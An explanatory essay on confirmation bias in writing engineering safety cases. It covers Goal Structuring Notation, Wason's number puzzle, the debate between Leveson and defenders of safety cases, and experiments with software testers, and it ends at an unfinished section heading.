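# Confirmation bias in building arguments that a system is safe

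## What a safety case is and what confirmation bias means

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Companies write them for railways, nuclear plants, oil platforms, aircraft and medical devices, often because a regulator or customer requires one. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour an existing belief or a conclusion already set. It is a risk in safety cases because whoever writes one knows from the start what the conclusion has to be. Nancy Leveson, a professor of engineering at MIT, argues that this invites one-sided evidence. Supporters of safety cases also take the problem seriously. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias among the main weaknesses of current practice.

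### The parts of a safety case

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes a safety case as a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The system may be a network of pipes, a piece of software or a set of operating procedures. Kelly says "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety. He includes the context because almost anything is dangerous if used in the wrong way, and he illustrates this by inviting the reader to try arguing that a house brick is safe.

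In Kelly's experience of reviewing safety cases, authors most often neglect the argument. He remarks that a company can have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case, and describes documents with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) and almost no explanation of how they bear on safety.

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, and a hazard log lists the known hazards and the status of each. Usage varies between industries. In the Embedded podcast interview *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, Chris Hobbs, who works on safety-critical operating systems at BlackBerry QNX, says he calls an iceberg the hazard and the chance of running into it the risk, while some standards would call the collision the hazard.

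Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York. A working group of practitioners maintains the definition, most recently in ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). A GSN diagram starts from a top claim, which the notation calls a goal, breaks it into smaller goals, and stops where an item of evidence, which it calls a solution, can support a goal directly. Here is a small invented one for an electric kettle whose hazard log has two entries, electric shock and fire:

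- Goal 1: The kettle is acceptably safe for boiling water in a home kitchen.
  - Goal 2: The risk of electric shock is as low as reasonably practicable.
    - Solution: report of insulation and earthing tests.
  - Goal 3: The risk of fire from boiling dry is as low as reasonably practicable.
    - Solution: results of boil-dry trials of the automatic cut-out.

In a diagram, the goals would be rectangles and the solutions circles, with arrows from each claim down to its support. A box between Goal 1 and the two goals below it could state the strategy ("argue over every hazard in the log"). Adelard, a firm that makes software for drawing these diagrams, treats the strategy box as optional where the step is obvious.

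Hawkins builds his own example, for an insulin infusion pump, in the same way. His top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and notes beside it specify which pump he means, what counts as routine use and what "adequately safe" means. The hazard log lists three hazards (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, infection), so he makes three sub-claims. He adds that after stating the top claim, the safety case's author is still supposed to find out whether it is true.

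Arguments of this kind are inductive, so the evidence makes the conclusion likely but doesn't prove it. Counter-evidence is always possible, and somebody has to look for it. The hazard log needs particular attention because a hazard that nobody wrote down gets no sub-claim and no evidence, and the diagram looks just as complete without it.

### Safety cases and prescriptive rules

The system's developer or operator writes the safety case, which independent assessors and the regulator or certification authority then review. Hawkins traces the practice to three disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Kelly adds the Clapham rail crash. In his account, the people responsible for Piper Alpha and Clapham had safety standards and knew of safety concerns, but had not shown that they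 had thought the dangers through systematically. The regulations that followed required them to show this. Safety cases have since spread to the rail, car, nuclear, aviation, medical, oil and gas, and defence industries.

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives a short history of the older approach, which was to prescribe specific safety measures. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, covering properties such as security as well as safety.) In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required at least two outlets from every seam. Similar rules for steam boilers called for testing them with water under pressure, fitting a safety valve, and drilling the rivet holes instead of punching them. Such rules can work very well. Britain had 561 boiler explosions in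 the decade to 1875 and 317 in the decade to 1895. Deaths fell from 636 to 185, although working pressures had risen and there were probably more boilers. Contemporaries credited better design, operation and technology.

Rushby objects to prescription because its rules reflect only accidents that have already happened. Many industries have therefore moved partway away from prescription. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and gives developers more choice of method, but it doesn't explicitly explain why meeting those objectives makes the software fit to fly. A safety case must include that explanation. The developer chooses the tests and analyses and must justify the choice.

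Hobbs makes the more practical complaint that standards take ten or fifteen years to introduce, so prescriptive ones lock in old techniques. His company argued for years that a technique recommended by its standard was useless, then gave up and hired some students to carry it out, just to comply. He prefers goal-based standards such as UL 4600, which requires makers of autonomous vehicles to demonstrate safety but lets them choose how.

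That freedom matters for bias because the party that wants approval selects most of the evidence in a safety case, whereas somebody with no stake in the particular boiler chose the tests in a boiler code. Fewer people also check the selection. Rushby's largest worry about custom-written cases is that only the developer and the certifier may ever examine one, while a whole community argues over a published guideline.

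### Three forms of confirmation bias

Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), a long review of the psychological evidence, uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing belief or current hypothesis. FORRT's *Confirmation bias*, a glossary entry for researchers, also includes recalling evidence in this way. A safety engineer could do any of the three.

Biased search means looking mainly where support is likely to turn up. A related error is to ask only whether a result fits the favoured hypothesis, and not how well it would fit the opposite. Nickerson expresses this comparison as a likelihood ratio, p(D|H) / p(D|not H), which is the probability of the observation D if the hypothesis H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. If a safe kettle passes a certain test 99 times in 100 and a dangerous one passes 95 times in 100, the ratio is about 1.04,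 so a pass provides almost no evidence that a kettle is safe.

Biased reading means judging the same evidence differently according to which side it helps. Nickerson describes experiments by Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether they favoured the theory it was applied to. Edwards (1996) proposes a mechanism in which people search their memory for material against an argument that conflicts with their beliefs, and what they find lowers their opinion of it. They do not scrutinise an argument this way when it agrees with their beliefs.

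Kuhn also found biased memory. When participants were later asked to recall their theories and the evidence, they tended to remember the two as agreeing better than they had. Some misremembered the evidence, and others misremembered their theory.

Nickerson's review describes two further findings that apply to both readers and writers of arguments. Jonathan Baron found that many people rate one-sided arguments above two-sided ones, which is a problem if safety reviewers do the same. David Perkins and colleagues found that people who had offered no reasons against their own view could produce some when explicitly asked. None of these studies involved safety engineers, but the second finding suggests that engineers could often supply the missing counter-arguments if asked.

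### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The best-known demonstration of biased search is a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave it to 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time. He told each student that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, which the student had to discover by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each. After each set, Wason said whether it fitted. Students were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

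One first-year student began with 8, 10, 12 ("two added each time"), which fitted the rule. So did 14, 16, 18, which she chose as "even numbers in order of magnitude", and then 20, 22, 24 and 1, 3, 5. She announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. She was wrong, because the actual rule required only that the numbers rise. Every set she had tried rose by two, so the answer was bound to be yes. She needed to try a set that broke her own rule but might still fit the actual one, such as 1, 4, 9. She eventually tried that set, after four wrong announcements, and finished in 17 minutes.

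A "no" would not necessarily have shown her that her guess was wrong. The set 6, 4, 2 breaks both Wason's rule and "add two each time", so she would get a "no" whichever rule was correct.

Six of the 29 students gave the correct rule at their first announcement, 22 gave a wrong one and one never announced anything. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried any set that conflicted with the reasons they had given. The successful students tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while those who got it wrong tried fewer than four. Thirteen students made exactly one wrong announcement, and ten of those got the rule right at the next attempt, so being told they were wrong was enough to make many of them change how they tested. Wason commented that in real life there is no authority to tell people whether their inferences are right. Someone writing a safety case may have a good reviewer to do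 this, but without one they may learn of a mistake only through an accident.

Wason's study was small, and it gave students a toy problem. He considered whether they had taken it for a familiar number-series question with a single right answer, or had thought the true rule too trivial to be the answer. He had also designed the task so that confirming tests alone would almost certainly mislead them.

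### When positive tests are sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, took up that last feature. They argued that Wason's students followed a positive test strategy, meaning they checked cases where their hypothesis predicted a yes. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the hypothesis and the true rule overlap. Every set that rises by two also fits the true rule, "rises", so no positive test could refute the students' guess. If the true rule had been "three even numbers", testing 1, 3, 5 would have produced a no and refuted the guess. If it had been "consecutive even numbers", which is narrower than the guess, only positive tests could have exposed the error.

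They also worked out which kind of test is more likely to catch a mistake when one does not know the overlap. Take 1,000 people, 100 of whom have some disease, and a hypothesis that also picks out 100 people but gets only 50 of them right. Examine someone the hypothesis picks, and the chance of finding an error is 50 in 100. Examine someone it passes over, and the chance is 50 in 900, about 6%. In general, if p is the share of cases with the property and the hypothesis picks out roughly the same share, then

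z⁺ ≈ z⁻ × (1 − p) / p

where z⁺ is the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does. For anything rarer than one case in two, positive tests are the better bet. Klayman and Ha think most real questions are of this sort, which may be why the habit persists.

The positive test strategy fails when the hypothesis is narrower than the true rule, as in Wason's puzzle. It is also weaker than negative testing when the property is common. If 90% of cases have the property, a negative test is nine times as likely as a positive one to find the error.

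Klayman and Ha's examples were about stars and diseases, but their analysis also applies to the kettle. We can treat the hazard log as a hypothesis about all the ways the kettle can hurt someone. If the log omits a hazard, such as the lid dropping off during pouring and scalding the user, then checking shock and fire again will never reveal it. This is Wason's trap, and avoiding it means searching beyond the log. Goal 3, by contrast, claims that the cut-out works whenever the kettle boils dry. A positive test can refute that claim, provided that somebody runs it on an old kettle full of limescale as well as a new one. Klayman and Ha themselves say to look for the case most likely to prove you wrong, whether it lies inside the hypothesis or outside it.

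They also report a variant of the puzzle by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, in which the experimenters labeled each set of numbers DAX or MED instead of answering yes or no. Participants tried even fewer negative tests than usual but did far better, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests on each. People may therefore search well for danger when they set out to show that a system is dangerous.

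### Bias, motivated reasoning and advocacy

Confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and strategic advocacy can each make a safety case one-sided. Most psychologists use "confirmation bias" to mean gathering and using evidence selectively without realising it. It occurs even in people who do not care about the answer, as Wason's students presumably did not care about his rule. Motivated reasoning is also unwitting, but it comes from wanting a certain conclusion. Strategic advocacy is knowingly presenting only the favourable evidence to win approval.

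Nickerson counts the motivated kind as a form of confirmation bias but treats deliberate case-building as separate. His example of the latter is a defence lawyer, who has no duty to weigh all the evidence evenly, as everyone in the courtroom knows. He concedes that deliberate and unwitting selection are hard to tell apart in practice. An engineer who leaves a failed boil-dry trial out of a kettle's safety case may never have looked for failures, may have persuaded herself that the trial was badly run, or may be hiding it. The finished document would look the same whichever explanation was true.

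## The argument that safety cases invite one-sided evidence

Nancy Leveson began studying safety cases while advising the presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were saying that safety cases would solve the industry's problems. She read everything she could find about them and wrote a paper against requiring them in the United States. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe, and "assurance case" for the broader category. This distinction matters because some of her opponents were defending something broader than safety cases as she defined them.

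Leveson (2014) summarised the paper in *NYTimes*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list that began with a newspaper article. She wrote that confirmation bias leads to incorrect safety cases and that reviewers suffer from it as much as authors do. Her reasoning, pieced together from this message and her lectures, is that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they will always find some, even for a dangerous system. The reviewer then reads that evidence with the same bias. If all of this is true, a regulator who approves a safety case has learned little about the system.

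### How the goal steers the search

In the lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson says that people focus on evidence that confirms their goal and interpret it to fit that goal, so engineers whose goal is to prove a system safe will concentrate on evidence that it is. This is plausible, given that Wason's students looked mainly for confirmation of a number rule even though they had no stake in it. Klayman and Ha's analysis limits the claim, though, because an engineer who tests a kettle's cut-out hoping it works can still see it fail.

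Tracy White is an engineer who had written a number of safety cases. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, accepted that authors start out intending to argue that the system is safe, and doubted that anyone would begin otherwise. But an author can claim only what the evidence supports. White had once worked on a safety case for the emergency door releases on a passenger train. An official inquiry into a rail accident at Waterfall had recommended the releases, so White expected to show that they made the train safer. Instead, the evidence showed that removing or disabling them would reduce the overall risk.

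This is a single case told by its author, and it concerned a device that the operator could remove. Someone who reached the same conclusion about a whole train would have found it much harder to report. White's rule also applies only to evidence already gathered, while part of Leveson's complaint is about evidence that nobody looked for.

Some supporters of safety cases agree with her that it is dangerous to set out to prove a system safe. In December 2013 she had complained on the same mailing list about the attitude that safety engineering exists to prove designs safe. She wrote that its purpose is to design safe systems, and that "Engineering is not about making 'arguments.'" Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, replied that even starting a project with the mindset that your job is to prove safety "is asking for trouble". But he thought engineers who write out their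 reasons for believing a system is safe would be better protected against bias, presumably because other people can then criticize those reasons.

Squair (2013), writing in the thread *Measurement + Control*, proposed that everyone stop producing safety cases. He had reviewed reports that American contractors wrote under MIL-STD-882, the US defence standard for system safety. The contractors typically stated that they had eliminated or controlled all the hazards identified in the report, but did not call the system safe. Squair admired the realism of this wording, which reminds a reader that there may be other hazards. In a safety case, he thought, an issue that nobody has included "falls off the edge of the table".

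### What selected evidence is worth

Leveson also claims in her slides that it is always possible to produce evidence that something is safe, whether or not it is. How much this matters depends on what a reader can learn from evidence that someone else has picked. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a reader starts out 90% confident that a new kettle cut-out is safe. The manufacturer runs ten independent tests. A safe cut-out passes each test with probability 0.95, and an unsafe one with probability 0.6. Six tests pass and four fail, but only the six passes go into the safety case.

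The reader's starting odds are 9 to 1 in favour of safety. Under Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the comparison that Nickerson recommends. A pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.58. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.4, which is one eighth, so it takes four or five passes to make up for a single failure. The reader's conclusion then depends heavily on what she knows about the selection:

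| What the reader knows | The odds of safety change by a factor of | Chance that the cut-out is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Six passes, which she takes for all the tests | 1.58⁶ ≈ 15.8 | 0.993 |
| Six passes, and that the author shows six whenever six of the ten exist | 0.9999 / 0.633 ≈ 1.58 | 0.934 |
| All ten results | 15.8 × (1/8)⁴ ≈ 0.0038 | 0.033 |

The reader in the second row knows how the author selects results, so she learns only that at least six of the ten tests passed. A safe cut-out passes at least six 99.99% of the time and an unsafe one 63% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the cut-out is safe. The six selected passes give her almost exactly as much evidence as one pass on a single test whose result the author would have reported either way.

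If the manufacturer can keep testing, the passes lose even that value. An unsafe cut-out will pass at least six of twenty tests 99.8% of the time. A reader who knows that the author will show her six passes whenever they exist is therefore left with the probability she started with, 0.900. This is exactly Leveson's claim that evidence the author could have produced whether or not the system was safe gives no reason to believe that it is safe.

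The second reader's suspicion keeps her from being as overconfident as the first, but she still thinks the cut-out is probably safe when the full results show that it is very probably unsafe. She would do much better if the author had to show every pass and she knew there had been ten tests, because she could then work out that four had failed. White's rule about claiming only what the evidence supports would not have helped her, because six passes support a claim of safety when nobody mentions the failures.

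The arithmetic is the same whatever the manufacturer's reason for omitting the four failures. But the example ignores that developers usually respond to a failed test by changing the design and testing again, and six passes out of six on the new design would be good evidence. The example also assumes that somebody ran the tests that failed. If a hazard is missing from the log, nobody may have tested for it, and there would then be no failures to omit.

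### Whether reviewers share the bias

Leveson doubts that regulators' reviewers can resemble the third reader in the table, or even the second. Her 2014 message cites no study showing that reviewers share the authors' bias, but it gives practical reasons why they would struggle to correct it. A developer who is free to choose the argument may use any method of analysis, and no regulator can be expert in all of them. She recalled a European regulator who told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they relied on the applicants' calculations of risk. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer.

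She also thought the United States would never hire enough people. By her figures, Norway had about 100 staff working on audits and compliance for 105 offshore installations, and Britain had roughly as many inspectors as rigs. The two responsible American agencies had about 60 inspectors in total for 3,500 installations.

In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, did not see why any of this would make a reviewer more biased under one regime than another. Assessors in civil aviation and assessors of safety cases, he pointed out, do much the same thing. They read documents full of arguments and evidence, and probably meet a couple of the people who wrote them. He knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems.

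Earlier that week he had asked why designated engineering representatives (DERs) in civil aviation did not suffer from the bias "in spades". The American aviation regulator authorises these engineers to check compliance on its behalf. Ferrell (2014), a consultant, answered in *NYTimes* that several DERs and government specialists review most of the same data, and at least one of the parties is supposed to be free of cost and schedule pressure. He said the arrangement fails when that pressure reaches the reviewers anyway, sometimes through politics. It also fails when reviewers check the format of documents instead of their technical content, which he saw happening increasingly often. Ferrell thought all this would be equally true if aviation adopted safety cases.

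If Ferrell is right, independent reviewers provide the protection, and a safety-case regime could have those too. Ladkin's wider conclusion that there is no systematic difference depends more on personal impressions. He worked closely with six to twelve professional assessors and saw no sign of bias in them, but a respectful colleague could easily miss a bias that the assessors themselves do not notice.

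Ladkin did describe one bias that he thought regulation caused. The international standard IEC 61508 lets a developer reuse old software as "proven in use" if there is "adequate documentation" of its record, but doesn't make clear what would be adequate. Few developers have the records needed to show this, so assessors come under pressure to accept less. Ladkin proposed spelling out what counts as adequate evidence, which he thought would be needed with or without safety cases. Leveson could reasonably take this as support, since it would give developers less freedom to decide what to submit.

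The offshore industry's reply came from Peter Wilkinson, who had regulated North Sea platforms for Britain's Health and Safety Executive and later helped set up Australia's offshore safety authority. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he agreed that Leveson had made important points about confirmation bias. He said this bias was why both countries put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator, and that she had paid too little attention to that challenge. He also objected to how much of her paper dealt with the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case he considered seriously flawed. Wilkinson was defending regimes he had helped to build, and he gave no evidence that their reviewers catch what safety case authors miss. Relying on the regulator's challenge also offers little protection in a country with one inspector for every 58 installations.

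### Looking for ways the system is unsafe

Leveson would rather have engineers look for danger while they are still designing the system. In her slides, she recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They then work out what the system must never do if it is to avoid accidents, and look for situations in which it would do those things.

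In the kettle, the cut-out is a controller and the heating element is what it controls. The element must not keep heating an empty kettle. Suppose the cut-out responds to steam and somebody leaves the lid open. The steam escapes without reaching the cut-out, so the element stays on and the kettle boils dry, even though every part works as its maker intended. An analyst who asked only which parts might break could easily miss this.

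Leveson reports that analysts using STPA on a new American missile defence system found so many ways for it to launch a missile by accident that the government delayed testing and deployment for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was operating exactly as intended. In a joint project with the Japanese space agency JAXA, her group compared STPA with fault tree analysis on an unmanned cargo spacecraft. The resulting chart has one category for causes of accidents that both methods found and another for causes that only STPA found, but none for causes that only the fault trees found.

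These reports come from the method's inventor, and listing more possible causes does not necessarily make a spacecraft safer. The reports are still encouraging evidence that putting the question this way helps. Tweney's participants also searched better when they had two rules to discover instead of one to confirm.

Engineers could still use STPA to fill the hazard log and then argue from the log, so the comparison with fault trees does not show that they should avoid writing a safety argument. Rae wanted somebody outside both camps to take one system through certification with STPA and GSN together, to show that designing for safety and demonstrating it are complementary.

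Someone must also decide whether the system may enter service, and Leveson has, if anything, grown more sceptical about that final judgement. Her July 2020 white paper on the limitations of safety assurance and GSN sets out, according to her summary in *Nancy's White Papers*, the difficulties of assuring safety after the design is complete, and some alternatives. *Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post by someone who attended her workshop talk on the same theme that month, reports that she wanted engineers to concentrate on producing safety requirements at the design stage. In the 2013 discussion she had allowed for a last step in which engineers package their development work for the regulator, which she thought would be simple if they had done that work properly. The engineers would still have to decide what to include, unless the regulator had already decided for them.

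### Following a prescribed process

In a later message to the *NYTimes* thread, Leveson argued that the regulator should decide. When the rules require a specific process, she wrote, "that is not subject to confirmation bias", because the developer does not choose what information to provide and cannot leave out negative evidence.

The kettle calculation supports part of this. If the regulator names ten tests in advance and insists on seeing every result, the reader arrives at 0.033 whatever the manufacturer hopes. But required tests still involve plenty of judgement. Somebody has to decide whether to test a new kettle or one full of limescale, and whether an odd result means that the kettle failed or that the thermometer was faulty. And a rule that requires a hazard analysis cannot list the hazards of a design that nobody has built before.

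Les Chambers, an engineer who had written the safety case for an environmental control system in an underground railway in Asia, pressed Leveson on this. He argued that every regime is vulnerable, because developers always present the evidence to the regulator and can always be selective about the facts. He said that proof of a review, even with beautiful paperwork, often has no bearing on the review's quality. He asked Leveson how prescription reduces the bias and whether she could give a real example. She replied with the claim about required processes, referred the list to her paper and said that she had run out of time for email discussions.

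Chambers's own project had features of both regimes. A team of 50 worked for three years under railway standards that prescribed the engineering process in detail and also required a safety case. His safety case recorded what the team had planned, what it had done and where the evidence was. Leveson answered that this was just a final report, which everybody writes, and that she was objecting to regimes in which developers decide how to meet a goal. Her answer fits her narrow definition, but it means that her objection does not apply to some of the documents that railway engineers call safety cases.

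She does not count MIL-STD-882 as a safety-case regime because it lays down specific procedures, but it is less rigid than this suggests. According to her slides, it specifies what developers should do but not how. Its tasks are optional until somebody imposes them on a particular project, and each developer writes a safety plan for the customer to approve. Developers therefore still make some choices, though these are narrower than in a safety-case regime and somebody else has to agree to them.

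Prescriptive standards also don't explain why following their rules should make a system safe, as Rushby noted about DO-178C. Wilkinson observes that proving this connection is as hard as proving any other safety claim. White's example was Piper Alpha, which had a deluge system, fire-resistant living quarters, lifeboats and emergency shut-offs. White believed it met many prescriptive requirements.

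### Comparing the two regimes

Ladkin disliked the psychological framing. In another message to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he called himself a "confirmation bias fundamentalist" who wanted to keep the term to its original use. He restated Leveson's claim without the term, saying that people are more likely to wrongly conclude that a system is acceptably safe under a safety-case regime than under one where developers apply specific protective measures and tick them off. This version is easier to test because it concerns how often people reach the wrong conclusion under each regime and does not require knowing how engineers think.

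Nobody seems to have tested this argument. Leveson complained on a mailing list in 2014 that advocates had not collected scientific evidence for safety cases, and noted that civil aviation has one of the best accident records without using them. But days earlier she had warned on the same list that linking accident rates to ways of regulating is "dicey at best", since countries and industries differ in so many other ways. That warning applies to her aviation example too. She also wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source for this and that the published North Sea data did not support it.

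Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three researchers at York, where GSN originated, have since conceded a good part of her argument. In *Safety Cases*, they reject some of the objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development. But they call the risk of confirmation bias credible and the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main study of whether safety cases work relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues remark that even if safety cases did nothing useful, the engineers who write them might still believe they were valuable.

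They concede that the risk deserves attention, but they do not estimate how often it does harm. They also point out that nobody has shown most other safety activities to be effective either. They would ask whether a safety case works better than the alternatives, and if so where and how. To answer that, researchers would need rival accounts of how writing a safety case affects the people involved. Leveson's argument is one. A 2003 review of Britain's offshore regime by the consultants Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, gives a more favourable one. It found good support for the view that safety cases had improved the identification of hazards, and in some companies nobody had previously thought about the operation in such a structured way. Both accounts could be true of the same company, if its engineers found hazards they had never considered and then argued too generously that they had dealt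 with them.

Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well the engineers understood how software failures could contribute to hazards, and would then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. They admit this would be expensive and industry might not pay for it.

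Rae thought that smaller questions could be answered. In his reply to Leveson he suggested that the two sides design experiments together, as opponents in a dispute in management science had once done. The experiments could test which errors reviewers are good and bad at spotting, and whether an explicit safety argument helps or hinders them. The two sides could also encourage some reviewers to believe beforehand that a system was probably safe, and see how many flaws those reviewers missed.

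## Experiments with software testers and engineers

Nobody seems to have run the experiments on safety reviewers that Rae suggested. The closest studies are of software testing. Researchers have found that testers mostly check that software works, even though their job is to find faults. Safety case authors, whose job is to argue that a system is safe, could well do the same. Researchers have had much more trouble showing that the testers' habit does any harm.

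### Tests that expect the software to work

Testers call a test positive if it uses the software as its makers intended, and negative if it uses the software in some other way. In the early 1990s, Teasley and colleagues found that people testing software preferred positive tests. *Empirical analyses of the factors affecting confirmation bias* (Calikli and Bener, 2010) attributes this preference to confirmation bias.

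A later experiment tested whether time pressure makes the habit worse. Forty-two graduate students designed test cases from a written specification, some of them under time pressure, and the experimenters counted how many cases followed the specification and how many departed from it. Most cases followed it, and time pressure made no significant difference. But the participants were students, and following the specification they were given is a reasonable way to start.

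Working testers describe themselves in much the same way. *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing* (Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm) surveyed 60 practitioners, about two thirds of whom had worked with testing for at least five years. Only 28% thought negative tests made up more than a quarter of their test suites, while 58% put the share lower and the rest did not know. Asked about bias in general, 87% called it a cause for concern in testing, but only 70% said it influenced their own judgement. All these answers are self-reported, and nobody checked them against the actual test suites.

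A preference for positive tests is not necessarily a mistake, for the reason Klayman and Ha gave. Enoiu and colleagues asked their respondents for the three most valuable tests of a field where users type a date. A good answer might be 29 February 2028. This is a positive test because the date is real, but a programmer could easily have got leap years wrong. Entering 45 October is a negative test that nearly any program would pass. Counting positive and negative tests therefore doesn't measure how hard a tester tried to make the software fail.

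### Puzzle scores and defects in real code

Calikli and Bener studied whether biased people produce worse software. They tested 28 computer engineering graduate students at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul and 36 developers and testers at a large European telecommunications company. Everyone did Wason's number puzzle and a 22-question written test based on another of his puzzles, the selection task.

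In the selection task, participants see four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and no 3 would refute the rule. Many people choose D and 3, although nothing behind the 3 could refute it. This looks like confirmation bias, but people may also pick D and 3 because the rule mentions them. Calikli and Bener included versions of the rule containing "not" to separate the two explanations. Their scoring method could not classify some participants.

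The ranges below run between the averages for the more experienced and less experienced members of each group:

| Measure | Students | Company staff |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract card questions answered correctly | 59–64% | 13–19% |
| Card questions about everyday life answered correctly | 88–91% | 71–72% |
| Minutes taken to find the number rule | 7–9 | 17–18 |
| Number sets that went against the person's own idea, for each set that fitted it | 0.65–1.30 | 1.11–1.12 |

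Calikli and Bener conclude that training in logic and mathematical proof lowers confirmation bias. The students were much better at the abstract questions and quicker at the number puzzle. But on the most direct measure of biased search, in the last row, the staff did at least as well as the students, whose average was about 0.98. The students may have been better at logic but no more willing to test their own ideas. Calikli and Bener report no significance test for the difference between students and staff, and they acknowledge that the staff, who were always rushing to finish the next release, may have been under more stress.

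Ladkin's teaching experience fits their conclusion better than this last measure does. He had taught logical reasoning for decades and could not recall confirmation bias having much systematic effect on how well people assessed arguments once they had learned how. But his students were judging arguments in a course and had no product to get approved.

Experience made little difference. Students who had worked longer in industry did better on the card questions about software (83% against 72%), but no other comparison between more and less experienced people was significant in either group. If this is right, a company can't rely on long service to overcome confirmation bias. However, the subgroups were small enough to hide a moderate effect. Calikli and Bener recommend giving testers regular time away from testing, as airlines do with jet pilots, but their data don't support this. They compared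 six experienced students who were still developing software with the experienced students who had stopped, and found no significant differences in scores.

The researchers also linked the scores to real defects in ten releases of the company's customer service software, which they followed between May and November 2009. Several developers usually worked on each file, so the researchers identified 124 combinations of developers and calculated the percentage of each combination's files that had defects. The developers' average test scores accounted for about 42% of the variation in these percentages.

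That is a large share for a few puzzles to explain, and there are reasons to doubt it. Only 17 developers made up the 124 combinations, so one careless developer could affect dozens of data points. The predictors also combined many scores, including speed and plain logical ability. Calikli and Bener do not report which scores went into each predictor, so a reader cannot tell which ones predicted defects, or even whether more biased developers produced more defects. Developers with low scores may also have worked on harder files.

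Calikli and Bener expected the testers with better puzzle strategies to report more bugs, but they reported fewer. Testers who reported more bugs also tended to let more defects through to customers, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the two counts. Calikli and Bener suggest that these testers may have had the worst code and too little time to test it. A tester with more code to check will find more bugs and also miss more, whether or not she is biased. Comparing the proportion of bugs each tester missed would have been more informative, and the company already kept the two counts needed to calculate it. The study gives the number of testers as 16 in one place and 11 in another.

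Calikli and Bener later argued that because of confirmation bias, developers may write tests that make their code run and neglect tests that could make it fail. This is a reasonable idea, but scores on card puzzles are an indirect way to test it. It would be better to look at the tests the developers wrote.

### Looking for bias in a group's conversation

Teams usually build safety cases, so it matters how people search for answers together. Enoiu and colleagues watched 12 people try to solve a dice puzzle. All of them had doctorates, or were working towards them, in fields related to software engineering. The players chose five dice from a collection of different colours, shapes and markings, rolled them, and showed them to an instructor, who replied with a number. They had to work out how the instructor got the number.

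The instructor was counting only the dots that surround a dot in the centre of a face. On an ordinary die, a five scores 4, a three scores 2, and a one scores 0 because no dots surround its central dot. Twos, fours and sixes have no central dot, so they also score 0. If the players roll 5, 3, 1, 6 and 2, the answer is 6. Dice with printed numerals add nothing, and if no die has any dots, the instructor reports an error.

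The players wrote down colours, shapes and numbers, and looked for patterns in them. When someone proposed a theory, the others tended to agree quickly and help test it, and the more confident players often decided what the group would try next. One group spent a long time on the idea that the dice encoded letters. Players also repeated rolls after they had already learned what they needed from them, and sometimes misremembered earlier results. A safety team could plausibly make the same mistakes, since people who share a theory can easily mistake their agreement for evidence.

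The experiment did not measure how common these biases were. The researchers read the transcripts and labelled the biases they recognised, and some of the labels are doubtful. For example, they labelled a player's request to ask the instructor for the correct answer as confirmation bias, but it could equally mean that the player had run out of theories.

Enoiu and colleagues also compared two kinds of training. Before the game, one group heard a talk about cognitive biases, and the other heard the talk and practised on a computer version of Wason's puzzle. Confirmation bias was common in both groups afterwards. The group that had practised planned its rolls more carefully but was also more cautious about risks. With so few participants, the difference could have come from the personalities in each group, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive. There was also no untrained group,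 so the experiment cannot show whether the talk helped.

### Hobbs's experiment on notation

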